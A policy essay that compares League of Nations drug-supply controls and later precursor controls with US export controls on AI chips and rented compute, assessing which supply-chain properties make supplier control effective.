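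National controls ended the business quickly. German factories converted 18.6 tonnes of morphine into unlisted drugs in 1929. Medical demand for such drugs, mostly for codeine, was at most about 6 tonnes, so roughly two-thirds of the 1929 figure had no medical purpose. After the German government brought the esters under control, the amount converted fell to 9.1 tonnes in 1930 and 4.1 tonnes in 1931. In Switzerland the equivalent figure fell from 5.5 tonnes to about 2 tonnes in a single year.

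The morphine esters show how a list of named products can fail even when every factory obeys the law. Manufacturers needed only a few months to switch to a product that wasn't listed, but governments needed years to update the list. Chipmakers could similarly redesign AI chips to fall outside rules that define them by their technical specifications.

### Factories outside the treaties

Other manufacturers moved abroad. According to Inglis, a single French factory made nearly 9,000 pounds (about 4 tonnes) of heroin in 1928. France had declared only about 80 pounds for 1926 through 1928 combined. The French government closed the factory, and heroin makers in Turkey offered its chemists jobs.

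Turkey grew opium and had not joined the 1925 treaty. At a meeting of manufacturing countries before the 1931 conference, a southern European government surprised the others by asking for an official share of the world market in morphine and heroin. It said it had exported over 2 tonnes of morphine and over 4 tonnes of heroin in the first half of 1930. Renborg, who reports this, doesn't name the country, but the quantities match Inglis's figures for Turkey. Some western European manufacturers had moved there with all their equipment when the 1925 treaty reduced their exports, and the government had licensed them without realising what they were doing.

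None of these drugs appeared in any country's import statistics. Inglis writes that they went to European countries that had ratified the treaty and should have declared them. At that rate Turkey would have exported over 12 tonnes a year, more than half the average annual leak from licensed factories in the late 1920s. So for a while, the move abroad may have undone much of what the treaty had achieved.

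The opium committee responded by questioning the country's foreign minister in a public meeting. His government cancelled the licences and joined the treaties. Turkey closed three large factories, and much of their equipment went to Bulgaria, where three or four new ones soon opened. One of these started work in October 1931 and made 1,500 kg of heroin within months. The world's doctors needed no more than 1,200 kg a year at the end of the 1930s. Smugglers carried the Bulgarian heroin in trunks through Germany and France to Hamburg and Marseille. The committee took up the case, and the Bulgarian government closed the factories too.

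These manufacturers could move easily because they needed little more than equipment, chemists and opium, which Turkey and Bulgaria both grew. But to operate openly and at a large scale, they also needed a government that would license them. The League could put pressure on that government, and the pressure worked quickly in these cases because the governments earned much less from the factories than they stood to lose in reputation. UNODC makes a similar point about the Board, whose formal powers were weak but whose criticism most countries wanted to avoid.

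Opium itself was harder to control. British India announced in 1926 that it would gradually reduce its non-medical exports, and they fell significantly. Persia and other producers then took over part of the market. The League had no treaty limiting how much opium a country could grow, and was still drafting one when the Second World War began.

### The 1931 Convention's ceiling on manufacture

By 1930 it was clear that controlling each shipment was not enough without a limit on how much factories could make. The opium committee proposed dividing world production among the countries that already had factories. Most delegates at the 1931 conference refused, because this would have given a few countries a permanent monopoly. Renborg says the French delegate, Gaston Bourgois, then worked out a replacement with the Japanese delegation almost overnight. Inglis credits A. E. Blanco, a former League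 official whose similar plan the committee had already rejected.

Under the new system, each government estimated how much of each drug its country would need in the coming year for medicine and science, including reserve stocks. A new Supervisory Body examined the estimates and could recommend reductions. If a government sent no estimate, the Supervisory Body made one for it, whether or not the country had joined the treaty. The total of the estimates was the legal limit on world production for that year. A country that had reached its limit had to stop making or importing the drug, though it could raise its estimate if it explained why.

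Suppose that Czechoslovakia had estimated its morphine needs at 240 kg, and that by October other countries had exported 230 kg to it. If Britain authorised the 50 kg order from Prague, the total would reach 280 kg. Under the 1925 treaty this would have been legal, since the wholesaler had a valid certificate. Under the 1931 treaty, the Board had to notify all member governments, and they could not authorise any more exports to Czechoslovakia that year. This embargo was compulsory, unlike the recommendations the Board could make under the earlier treaty. The League's Assembly reported in 1934 that the Board had used it several times in the past year.

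The main weakness was that governments still wrote their own estimates. Switzerland could again have asked for 70 times as much heroin per head as Germany, and the Supervisory Body could only have disputed the figure. But inflated estimates were now public, and other governments could question them.

Purchasers could still buy from any country, which helped win over governments that had objected to quotas. The treaty came into force in July 1933, and sixty-seven countries eventually joined, including the United States and the other large manufacturers. The United States had stayed out of the 1925 treaty because that treaty did not limit production.

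Licensed output fell sharply. Heroin production reported by governments dropped from nearly 4,000 kg in 1930 to about 1,100 kg in 1934 and about 600 kg in 1935. It then recovered somewhat, averaging about 900 kg a year from 1934 to 1937. The Board concluded that by 1934 or 1935 legal production of opiates and cocaine was close to legitimate demand. In some years factories made less than doctors needed, and countries had to draw on their stocks.

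The 1931 treaty was not the only cause of this decline. The 1925 treaty and new national laws were already having an effect, and much of the fall in the cocaine trade came before either treaty. Legal production of cocaine fell from 12 tonnes in 1920 to 5.7 tonnes in 1929, according to UNODC. Exports of coca leaf from Java and Peru fell from 2,130 tonnes in 1920 to 247 tonnes in 1933, but they were already down to 535 tonnes in 1928, when the 1925 treaty had been in force for only three months. The fall also looks larger because 1920 was an unusually good year for exporters. Doctors were learning about the risks of cocaine and switching to other medicines, so the trade would probably have shrunk without the treaties.

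### Secret factories and a state factory

Once drugs became hard to get from licensed factories, traffickers began making their own. Police and other authorities discovered 54 secret factories between 1929 and 1936, including 16 in 1934 and 17 in 1935. Most were small laboratories with simple equipment, and they tended to be in or near places with plenty of opium. The count is a poor measure of how much secret factories produced, since it leaves out those that nobody found, and a rise in discoveries may mean only that the police were looking harder.

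The League tried to deal with these factories through criminal law. The 1936 Convention for the Suppression of the Illicit Traffic obliged governments to punish traffickers severely and made it easier to extradite them. This was a shift from supervising legitimate suppliers, which can't control people who never apply for a licence. But few countries joined, and the treaty took effect only in October 1939, after the war had begun.

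In East Asia, governments sometimes supplied the drugs themselves. A factory in Seoul, run by the Japanese authorities who ruled Korea, made 1,244 kg of heroin in 1938 and 1,327 kg in 1939, according to the US Commissioner of Narcotics. Each year's output was more than the whole world's medical needs. The factory sent 2,400 kg to the drug monopoly in Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. China's normal medical needs, including those of Manchuria, had been about 15 kg a year.

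Neither treaty provided a remedy for this. Import certificates work only if the importing government wants to keep drugs out, and here Japan controlled both the importing and exporting sides. The Board could recommend an embargo on exports to Manchukuo, but this would hardly have stopped Japan from supplying territory it controlled. Japan had also left the League in 1933. In 1947 the Board judged that the two treaties had largely achieved their main aims for manufactured drugs, with the one exception of illegal heroin manufacture in Japan and Korea.

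### Did the total supply of drugs fall?

Egypt provides the best evidence that supply fell along with licensed output. Estimates from the late 1920s put the number of people addicted there at about half a million, in a population of 14 million. Heroin came mostly from western Europe at first and later from Turkey. The authorities recorded the following numbers of seizures:

| Year | Heroin | Hashish | Opium |
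|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 8,150 | 1,865 | 720 |
| 1929 | 10,000 | 2,935 | 681 |
| 1930 | 7,456 | 2,534 | 756 |
| 1931 | 6,947 | 2,789 | 1,433 |
| 1932 | 1,685 | 1,759 | 989 |
| 1933 | 377 | 1,214 | 1,052 |
| 1934 | 261 | 1,173 | 992 |

Heroin seizures in Egypt fell by 97 per cent in five years. Seizures are an imperfect measure of supply because they also depend on how hard the police search, but the Egyptian police were clearly still searching, since they kept finding hashish and opium. There must therefore have been much less heroin around.

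Seizures fell by about 30 per cent between 1929 and 1931, when western European governments were tightening their controls and Turkish factories were replacing the lost supply. They collapsed in 1932, after the Turkish and Bulgarian factories had closed. This suggests that western European controls were only partly effective, and that supply fell sharply only when manufacturers ran out of countries where they could get a licence. Policing also contributed to the decline, since Egypt had increased its penalties for trafficking and possession in the mid-1920s and set up a narcotics bureau in 1929 that paid informers generously.

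People still used drugs when there was less heroin. Thomas Russell, the British head of the Egyptian bureau, observed that when heroin became too expensive, people turned to tobacco mixed with henbane, a poisonous plant that grows wild in Egypt, or drank large amounts of very strong stewed tea. In the 1930s the authorities resorted to closing teashops and smashing their utensils.

The American heroin trade also declined sharply between about 1930 and 1932, and dealers usually diluted the heroin that remained, as one would expect if the drug had become scarce.

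The world total is much harder to judge. Licensed factories leaked at least 20 tonnes of drugs a year in the late 1920s. Secret and unregulated factories would have had to make about that much in the mid-1930s to keep the supply constant. The small laboratories that the police found probably could not do this, and even the Seoul factory made only 1.3 tonnes a year. So the supply of manufactured drugs probably fell, perhaps by a lot.

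However, the level of production before the controls is uncertain. The French factory that failed to declare its production in 1928 made about as much heroin as all the world's governments reported for 1930. Real output was therefore higher than the official figures suggest, so the fall in licensed production may have been even larger than it looks.

The biggest unknown is China. China's imports of manufactured drugs were rising very quickly at the end of the 1920s, according to UNODC, and after the Second World War the Allies discovered large heroin factories in territory that Japan had occupied. Nobody knows how much these factories produced in total. If there were many like the one in Seoul, they could have replaced much of what Europe had stopped sending.

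The figures for manufactured drugs also don't show what happened to opium. China had cut poppy growing drastically before the revolution of 1911, but warlords later came to depend on opium taxes, and many farmers went back to growing poppies. Many Chinese users switched between opium, morphine and heroin depending on price and policing, so a fall in one drug could easily have meant a rise in another. There are no reliable production figures to check this. Even the Chinese figures from before 1911 are disputed. UNODC uses them as the baseline for its account of a century of progress in drug control, but *Rewriting history*, the Transnational Institute's reply, dismisses that comparison as a fabrication.

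Legal opium smoking continued under these treaties. In 1939, state monopolies still sold prepared opium in nine countries and territories, including Hong Kong, Siam, British Malaya and French Indochina, although their governments had promised in 1912 to suppress it gradually.

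## Which properties of a supply chain make supplier control effective?

The drug controls of the 1920s and 1930s stopped most of the diversion from licensed factories, but only after governments had dealt with unlisted drugs and with manufacturers who moved abroad. Rules on AI chips start from a stronger position, because very few companies can make advanced chips and newcomers need many years to catch up. Their main weaknesses are that chips last for years and that China, the main target of the American rules, wants more computing power.

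The best-known case for governing AI through compute rests on four properties, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out as follows:

- **Detectable:** Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips, usually in large buildings that consume a lot of power.
- **Excludable:** Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Nobody can do this with an algorithm once it is published.
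- **Quantifiable:** Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections.
- **Concentrated:** One company, or a handful, dominates several steps of the supply chain.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on detectability, quantifiability, excludability and concentration. They rate a trained model low on the first two, medium on excludability, and high on concentration.

The excludability rating fits rented chips best, because a company that sells a chip gives the buyer the power to exclude others from using it. Detectability is also limited, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which models run inside it.

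### How concentrated is the compute supply chain?

The AI chip supply chain is narrowest at chipmaking equipment. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

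Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Sastry and colleagues had put Nvidia's share of the market for data centre graphics chips above 90 per cent, but that figure left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about a third of Nvidia's expected quarterly average for 2026.

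Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had about a quarter. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent out part of their compute. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rented abroad. A separate estimate from customs records puts China's share of the compute sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent and the US share at 72 per cent.

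These figures are much higher than any in the opium trade, which had countless growers, and probably higher than in the morphine trade. But a concentrated supply chain also gives a few governments the power to block an agreement. Germany's near-monopoly on cocaine manufacture is why its delegates could weaken the Hague Convention so much. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory companies are South Korean, so the United States depends on other governments for much of its control over chips.

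### How hard is it to start new production?

Concentration among suppliers is useful only if new producers can't easily enter the market. Heroin makers who lost their licences in one country could set up in another within months. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, by contrast, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the best test of how quickly a well-resourced newcomer can catch up. American export controls have cut it off from TSMC's factories and restrict its access to foreign memory. Epoch AI gives these estimates for 2026:

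| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are much weaker, so it will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Its best chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

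Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's chip production. Of its 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

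These forecasts depend on guesses about factory output and smuggling. The comparison also leaves out software, where Nvidia is ahead, and Huawei's skill at connecting large numbers of chips. But the gap is so large that even big errors would not close it.

How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. They seem to be keeping China's total computing power well below America's, but they are not stopping China from training advanced models, because training one takes only tens of thousands of chips. Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, and its annual output has nearly doubled since then.

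### A test on methamphetamine ingredients

Methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, provides the clearest measurement of what happens when a government closes a concentrated source of supply. Its makers need ephedrine or the closely related pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Ephedrine is a closer parallel to chips than a finished drug is. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making these ingredients takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to an Oregonian investigation summarised in Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

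In mid-1995 the US government shut down companies that were diverting large amounts of these ingredients to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used Californian records to compare the periods before and after the closures. Because these were sudden, their effects are easier to separate from gradual changes in drug use.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
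|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell by 50 per cent | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

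Price is the least informative of these measures, because a gram sold at the old price may have contained much less of the drug. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55 per cent, but there was no sign of a large drop in property or violent crime.

*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a review of research on ingredient controls by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), reports that hospital admissions for cannabis, heroin and cocaine did not change. A general change in drug use or hospital practice is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in methamphetamine cases.

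The closures may not explain the whole drop, though. Other researchers attribute a very similar drop in California, where hospital admissions fell 48 per cent, to a federal law that tightened ingredient controls in the same year. American and foreign officials had also blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine over the 18 months ending in 1995. All three measures restricted the supply of the same ingredients, so the episode is still good evidence that such restrictions can work, but it can't show how much the closures would have achieved on their own.

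Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the success to a "highly concentrated input supply market". They thought it might be hard to repeat with cocaine and heroin, whose sources of supply are less centralised. That was perhaps too pessimistic, because heroin makers still needed an industrial chemical even though poppy growers are scattered. Giommoni and colleagues report that heroin prices rose by 93 per cent after a 1989 American law restricted chemicals used to make the drug, and that the reduction in supply lasted two to five years.

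Of the 37 controls on drug ingredients in the review, 14 worked. Both company closures worked (the other was in Mexico in 2007), as did five of the ten rules on wholesalers and seven of the 25 rules on retail sales. This fits the theory that supplier control works best where a trade passes through few companies. But researchers are more likely to study a closure if the company was important, so the review probably overstates how well closures work.

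Chip buyers would probably take longer than methamphetamine makers to recover from losing their suppliers. The drug makers could find other existing sources of ephedrine, while a chip buyer cut off from companies that sell TSMC-made chips would have to wait for a supplier like Huawei to expand. But the initial shock would be milder, because the buyer's existing chips would keep working.

### Can buyers switch to something else?

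The methamphetamine market recovered from the 1995 shock because there are "just too many ways" for suppliers to adapt, as the public health researcher Pollack puts it in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. Suppliers adapted repeatedly to American laws on the drug's ingredients. Dobkin and colleagues describe how a 1988 law controlled ephedrine powder but not tablets, so makers switched to tablets. Congress then restricted tablets, but later laws exempted medicines in blister packs. Many laboratories turned to ordinary cold medicines, which 35 states restricted between 2004 and 2006.

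The state laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent. Dobkin and colleagues found no change in how much methamphetamine people used, probably because more of it came from Mexico. Freylejer and Orr, whose study Giommoni and colleagues summarise, found that prices rose, but they estimate that Mexican imports prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the increase that would otherwise have occurred.

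Controlling substitutes can make a control's effects last longer. Cocaine makers use potassium permanganate, which the United States began to control in 1989. Cocaine prices rose by 36 per cent, but supply recovered within a year or two. Sodium permanganate works as a substitute, and American production and exports of it surged in the early 2000s. When the United States controlled that too, in 2006, cocaine prices doubled and the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by about a third. Neither supply nor use had recovered much when the studies ended five to eight years later. These effects lasted much longer than those of the 1989 control, though other changes in the cocaine trade may have contributed.

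For AI chips, the main substitute is a larger number of weaker chips. Huawei sells a system that links 384 of its chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. It is also using slower memory in half of this year's chips, a workaround that suits some kinds of AI work better than others. These substitutes cost more and use more electricity, and in that respect they are worse than benzoylmorphine was as a substitute for heroin.

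Better algorithms can also substitute for computing power, because they reduce the amount needed to reach a given level of ability. Export rules cannot stop researchers from thinking of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that controls still matter at the frontier, because the companies with the most computing power can use the same improvements to build more capable systems. This argument is convincing for races between companies or countries, but it is weak if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability that takes less computing power to reach each year.

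### Is the good easy to hide, and does it last?

A single AI chip is easy to smuggle. An H100, which sold for about $34,000 at its release, is small enough to carry by hand. Port officials can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips give off nothing unusual.

Large numbers of chips are much harder to hide once they are running. Each draws about 1,000 watts, so 10,000 of them need around 10 megawatts before cooling, and the biggest data centres need far more. An owner could build underground, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer concealed this way. Morphine was easy to spot only at the factory, whereas chips become easy to spot again when a buyer assembles thousands of them in one place. But by then they may be in a country whose government will not give them back.

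Unlike drugs, chips also remain useful for years. Epoch AI found that companies typically kept training frontier models on a leading chip until nearly four years after its release.

A fixed stock of chips still becomes a smaller share of the world's compute as others buy more. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total AI compute grew at that rate, a country that began with 10 per cent of it and could buy no more would have 4 per cent after one year and less than 1 per cent after three. But it could still run every model it could run when its purchases stopped, and probably better ones as algorithms improved.

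### Does the destination government want the goods kept out?

The Hague Convention's export rules mostly helped importing governments to enforce their own laws. Articles 3 and 13 made the exporter's duties depend on the importing country's bans and licences. Article 8, in the translation by His Majesty's Stationery Office, likewise required exporters of prepared opium to follow the regulations of any country that wanted to restrict its entry. If China had legalised opium imports, Article 3 would no longer have obliged anyone to stop shipments to it.

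Importing governments also had to act. Article 15 required the foreign powers with treaty rights in China to help prevent smuggling into China, and required China to prevent smuggling from its territory into those powers' colonies and leased territories. The later certificate system depended on importing governments even more.

American chip rules reverse this relationship. The US government decides which chips China may have, and the Chinese government does not share the goal of limiting China's computing power. The United States therefore lacks most of the help that the drug treaties relied on. Chinese customs officers have little reason to search for chips, and American inspectors can enter a Chinese data centre only if China lets them in. Reselling a smuggled chip in Shenzhen may break an American rule, but the Chinese police have no obvious interest in enforcing it. This is probably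 one reason why so many chips get through, an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

China itself restricts some imports of AI chips. By March 2026 Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s, a more advanced chip than the H100, to meet Chinese demand. It then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports, and later said it had secured approvals and would restart, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The delay helped Huawei, which expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

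The Chinese government sometimes wants American chips kept out, but only because it wants Chinese companies to make their own, and it is expanding domestic production as fast as it can. Under its earlier opium agreement with Britain, by contrast, China was to eliminate its own poppy fields as imports ended.

The history of drug control suggests that a willing destination government helps a lot but isn't enough. Imperial China wanted morphine kept out and mostly failed. The treaties could do nothing about Japan's heroin shipments to Manchukuo, which the authorities at both ends supported. Without China's help, the chip controls depend on there being few alternative producers. If Huawei or another company solved its memory and manufacturing problems, little else would keep the controls effective.

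### How five goods compare

The table rates how much each property helps a government control suppliers. The drug ratings refer to the period of the Convention and its successors.

| Property | Raw opium | Factory-made morphine | AI chips | Rented compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Medium: fields are visible but scattered | Medium: large factories are easy to find, small laboratories are not | High: there are few factories, and big data centres stand out | High: providers know where their machines are | Low: a copy has no visible footprint |
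| Excludable | Low: growers can sell to any merchant | Medium: a factory can refuse an order but can't control resale | Medium: a seller loses control after the sale | High: the provider can cut off a customer | Low once published, high while the developer keeps them secret |
| Quantifiable | Medium: it is easy to weigh, but strength varies | High: it is a uniform chemical | High: officials can count chips and measure their speed | High: providers record usage for billing | Low: nobody can count the copies |
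| Concentrated | Low: there are countless growers | Medium: a few large makers, in several countries | High: TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced fabrication | Medium: five companies own most compute, but many smaller ones rent it out | Medium: few developers make the best models, but anyone can share a published one |
| Hard to start new production | Low: a farmer needs land, seed and a season | Low: new factories opened within months | High: Huawei is still far behind Nvidia | Medium: a new provider needs chips and power | Low: copying is almost free, though training is expensive |
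| Few substitutes | Low: users switched to morphine | Low: chemists made similar drugs | Medium: weaker chips work at a higher cost | Medium: customers can buy chips instead | Low: many models can do the same tasks |
| Hard to hide | Medium: it is bulky | Low: it fits in small packets | Medium: chips are easy to smuggle but hard to run secretly in bulk | High: the chips stay in the provider's building | Low: a disk can hold them |
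| Used up | High: smokers and eaters consume it | High: patients and other users consume it | Low: chips last for years | High: access ends when the provider stops it | Low: files do not wear out |
| Destination government wants it kept out | Medium: China did, but colonial monopolies sold it | Medium: China and Egypt did, Manchukuo's rulers did not | Low: China wants more computing power | High: the provider's government can act without the customer's | Low: a download passes no customs post |

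The ratings should not be added up, because one serious weakness can defeat a control. Morphine was easy to measure and came from a small number of large factories, but this did little to make control effective while manufacturers could open new factories or change the molecule.

Rented compute does best on most rows. This suggests that a government worried about foreign AI development would keep more control by letting foreign customers rent chips located in its own territory than by selling chips to them. But the customers know this too, and a country that expects to be cut off in a crisis has good reason to buy or build its own chips.

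### How far does the comparison with uranium hold?

Supporters of compute governance more often compare chips with uranium than with opium. Governments track uranium from the mine through the plants that enrich it for use in reactors or bombs. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way, using serial numbers and inspections. Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them rely on a single manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, controls equipment and materials that have both civilian and nuclear uses, and each of these has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

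Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several flaws in the comparison between AI chips and uranium. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like uranium itself. Releasing a model's weights also has no nuclear equivalent. It lets people skip the expensive step of training, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without the nuclear material.

A more practical objection is that chips have many ordinary uses. Computing has contributed so much to the economy partly because people rarely need permission to do it, and rules that interfered with this could do great economic harm. Enriched uranium has only a few uses, and an inspector can infer a good deal about which one its owner intends from the degree of enrichment. But an inspector can learn almost nothing from a chip's specifications about whether its owner will use it to design medicines or cyberattacks.

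The reply is that governments can leave most chips alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. Governments can also regulate only very large concentrations of AI chips. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set reporting requirements for computing clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100 chips at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. No ordinary consumer or university laboratory has close to that many.

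This answers the worry about ordinary computer users quite well, though less well than it once did, because AI chips are no longer a tiny part of the chip industry. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced chip production in 2025. That figure measures silicon rather than the number of chips, and AI chips are unusually large, so it doesn't contradict the earlier estimate.

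The reply also does not help officials tell good uses from bad ones inside a large data centre, where most of the work is likely to be harmless. A fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary businesses as chips get faster, and raising it exempts systems that would once have counted as dangerous. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. They also warn that people may eventually be able to train advanced models by linking many gaming chips together, and rules that exempt consumer hardware would then not cover those models.

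## What do current rules require of chip sellers and compute providers?

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Chip sellers and compute providers must therefore find out who their customers are and who owns them. These duties closely resemble the Hague Convention's rules on exports. However, they barely apply to sales inside the United States, and no multilateral treaty requires them.

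### From the first chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the first rules on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips and the computers that contain them, as BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections and selling them in China. Heroin makers had responded to controls in a similar way in the 1920s, by switching to other morphine esters.

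BIS closed this gap after a year by basing the limits on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The strictest controls now apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and to some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area. The area test makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting one big chip into several small ones.

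From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, and are called "listed countries" below. The requirement applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore.

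The most ambitious scheme was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first tier would be exempt from licensing, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, such as China, could expect refusal. BIS also planned to give countries allocations measured in TPP and to count chip exports against them. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a public dashboard for tracking how much of each allocation exporters had used. The rule also controlled the export of some models' unpublished weights.

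Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies. This left exporters unsure which of the older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that the 2023 requirement on companies headquartered in listed countries remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

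### Which chips can China buy?

In January 2026 BIS loosened the rules on direct sales to China. It had previously applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for any chip above the limits. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's newer chips are too powerful to qualify.

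The rule caps the combined TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received since its launch. If American customers have received a million H200s, for example, exporters can ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

The chip cap is much looser than the limit in the 1931 drug treaty, which restricted manufacture to estimated medical need. The cap is set separately for each product and rises whenever American companies buy more. BIS's stated aim is to keep China's capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and it does not estimate how much computing power Chinese buyers need.

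The exporter must also provide information about the buyer:

- The buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which must prevent military users and other prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.
- A list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.
- A description of the physical security at the site.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, an assurance that it will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

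The last condition is unusual because it covers what people make with the chips as well as the chips. But the exporter gets most of this information from the Chinese buyer. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", so it is unclear how much it can verify.

BIS can check the chips more easily than it can check the buyer. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the chips leave the United States. President Trump imposed a 25 per cent import duty on a similar range of chips at the same time, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, so those bound for China have to enter the United States for testing and would generally incur the duty on the way. The American government thus earns money from a trade it regulates,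 as British India did from opium, though the revenue is a far smaller share of its budget.

BIS expected the change to add only about 100 licence applications a year. That shows how few companies the government has to deal with when it controls chips at the point of sale.

### How does the remote-access rule work?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence, as long as somebody else owned the chips. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

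BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in listed countries. BIS decides on applications case by case. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because a presidential order replaced the older term. It covers ordinary AI chips and applies whether or not anyone has built a superhuman system.

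"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Providers must add up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Splitting one cluster between two linked data centres therefore does not keep a provider below the limit.

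Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 and rents 500 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The rented chips have about 15,800 TPP each, or 7.9 million in total, and the company needs no licence. If the developer asks for 300 more, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the company must get a licence first. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no chip has moved or changed owner. This applies even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original export.

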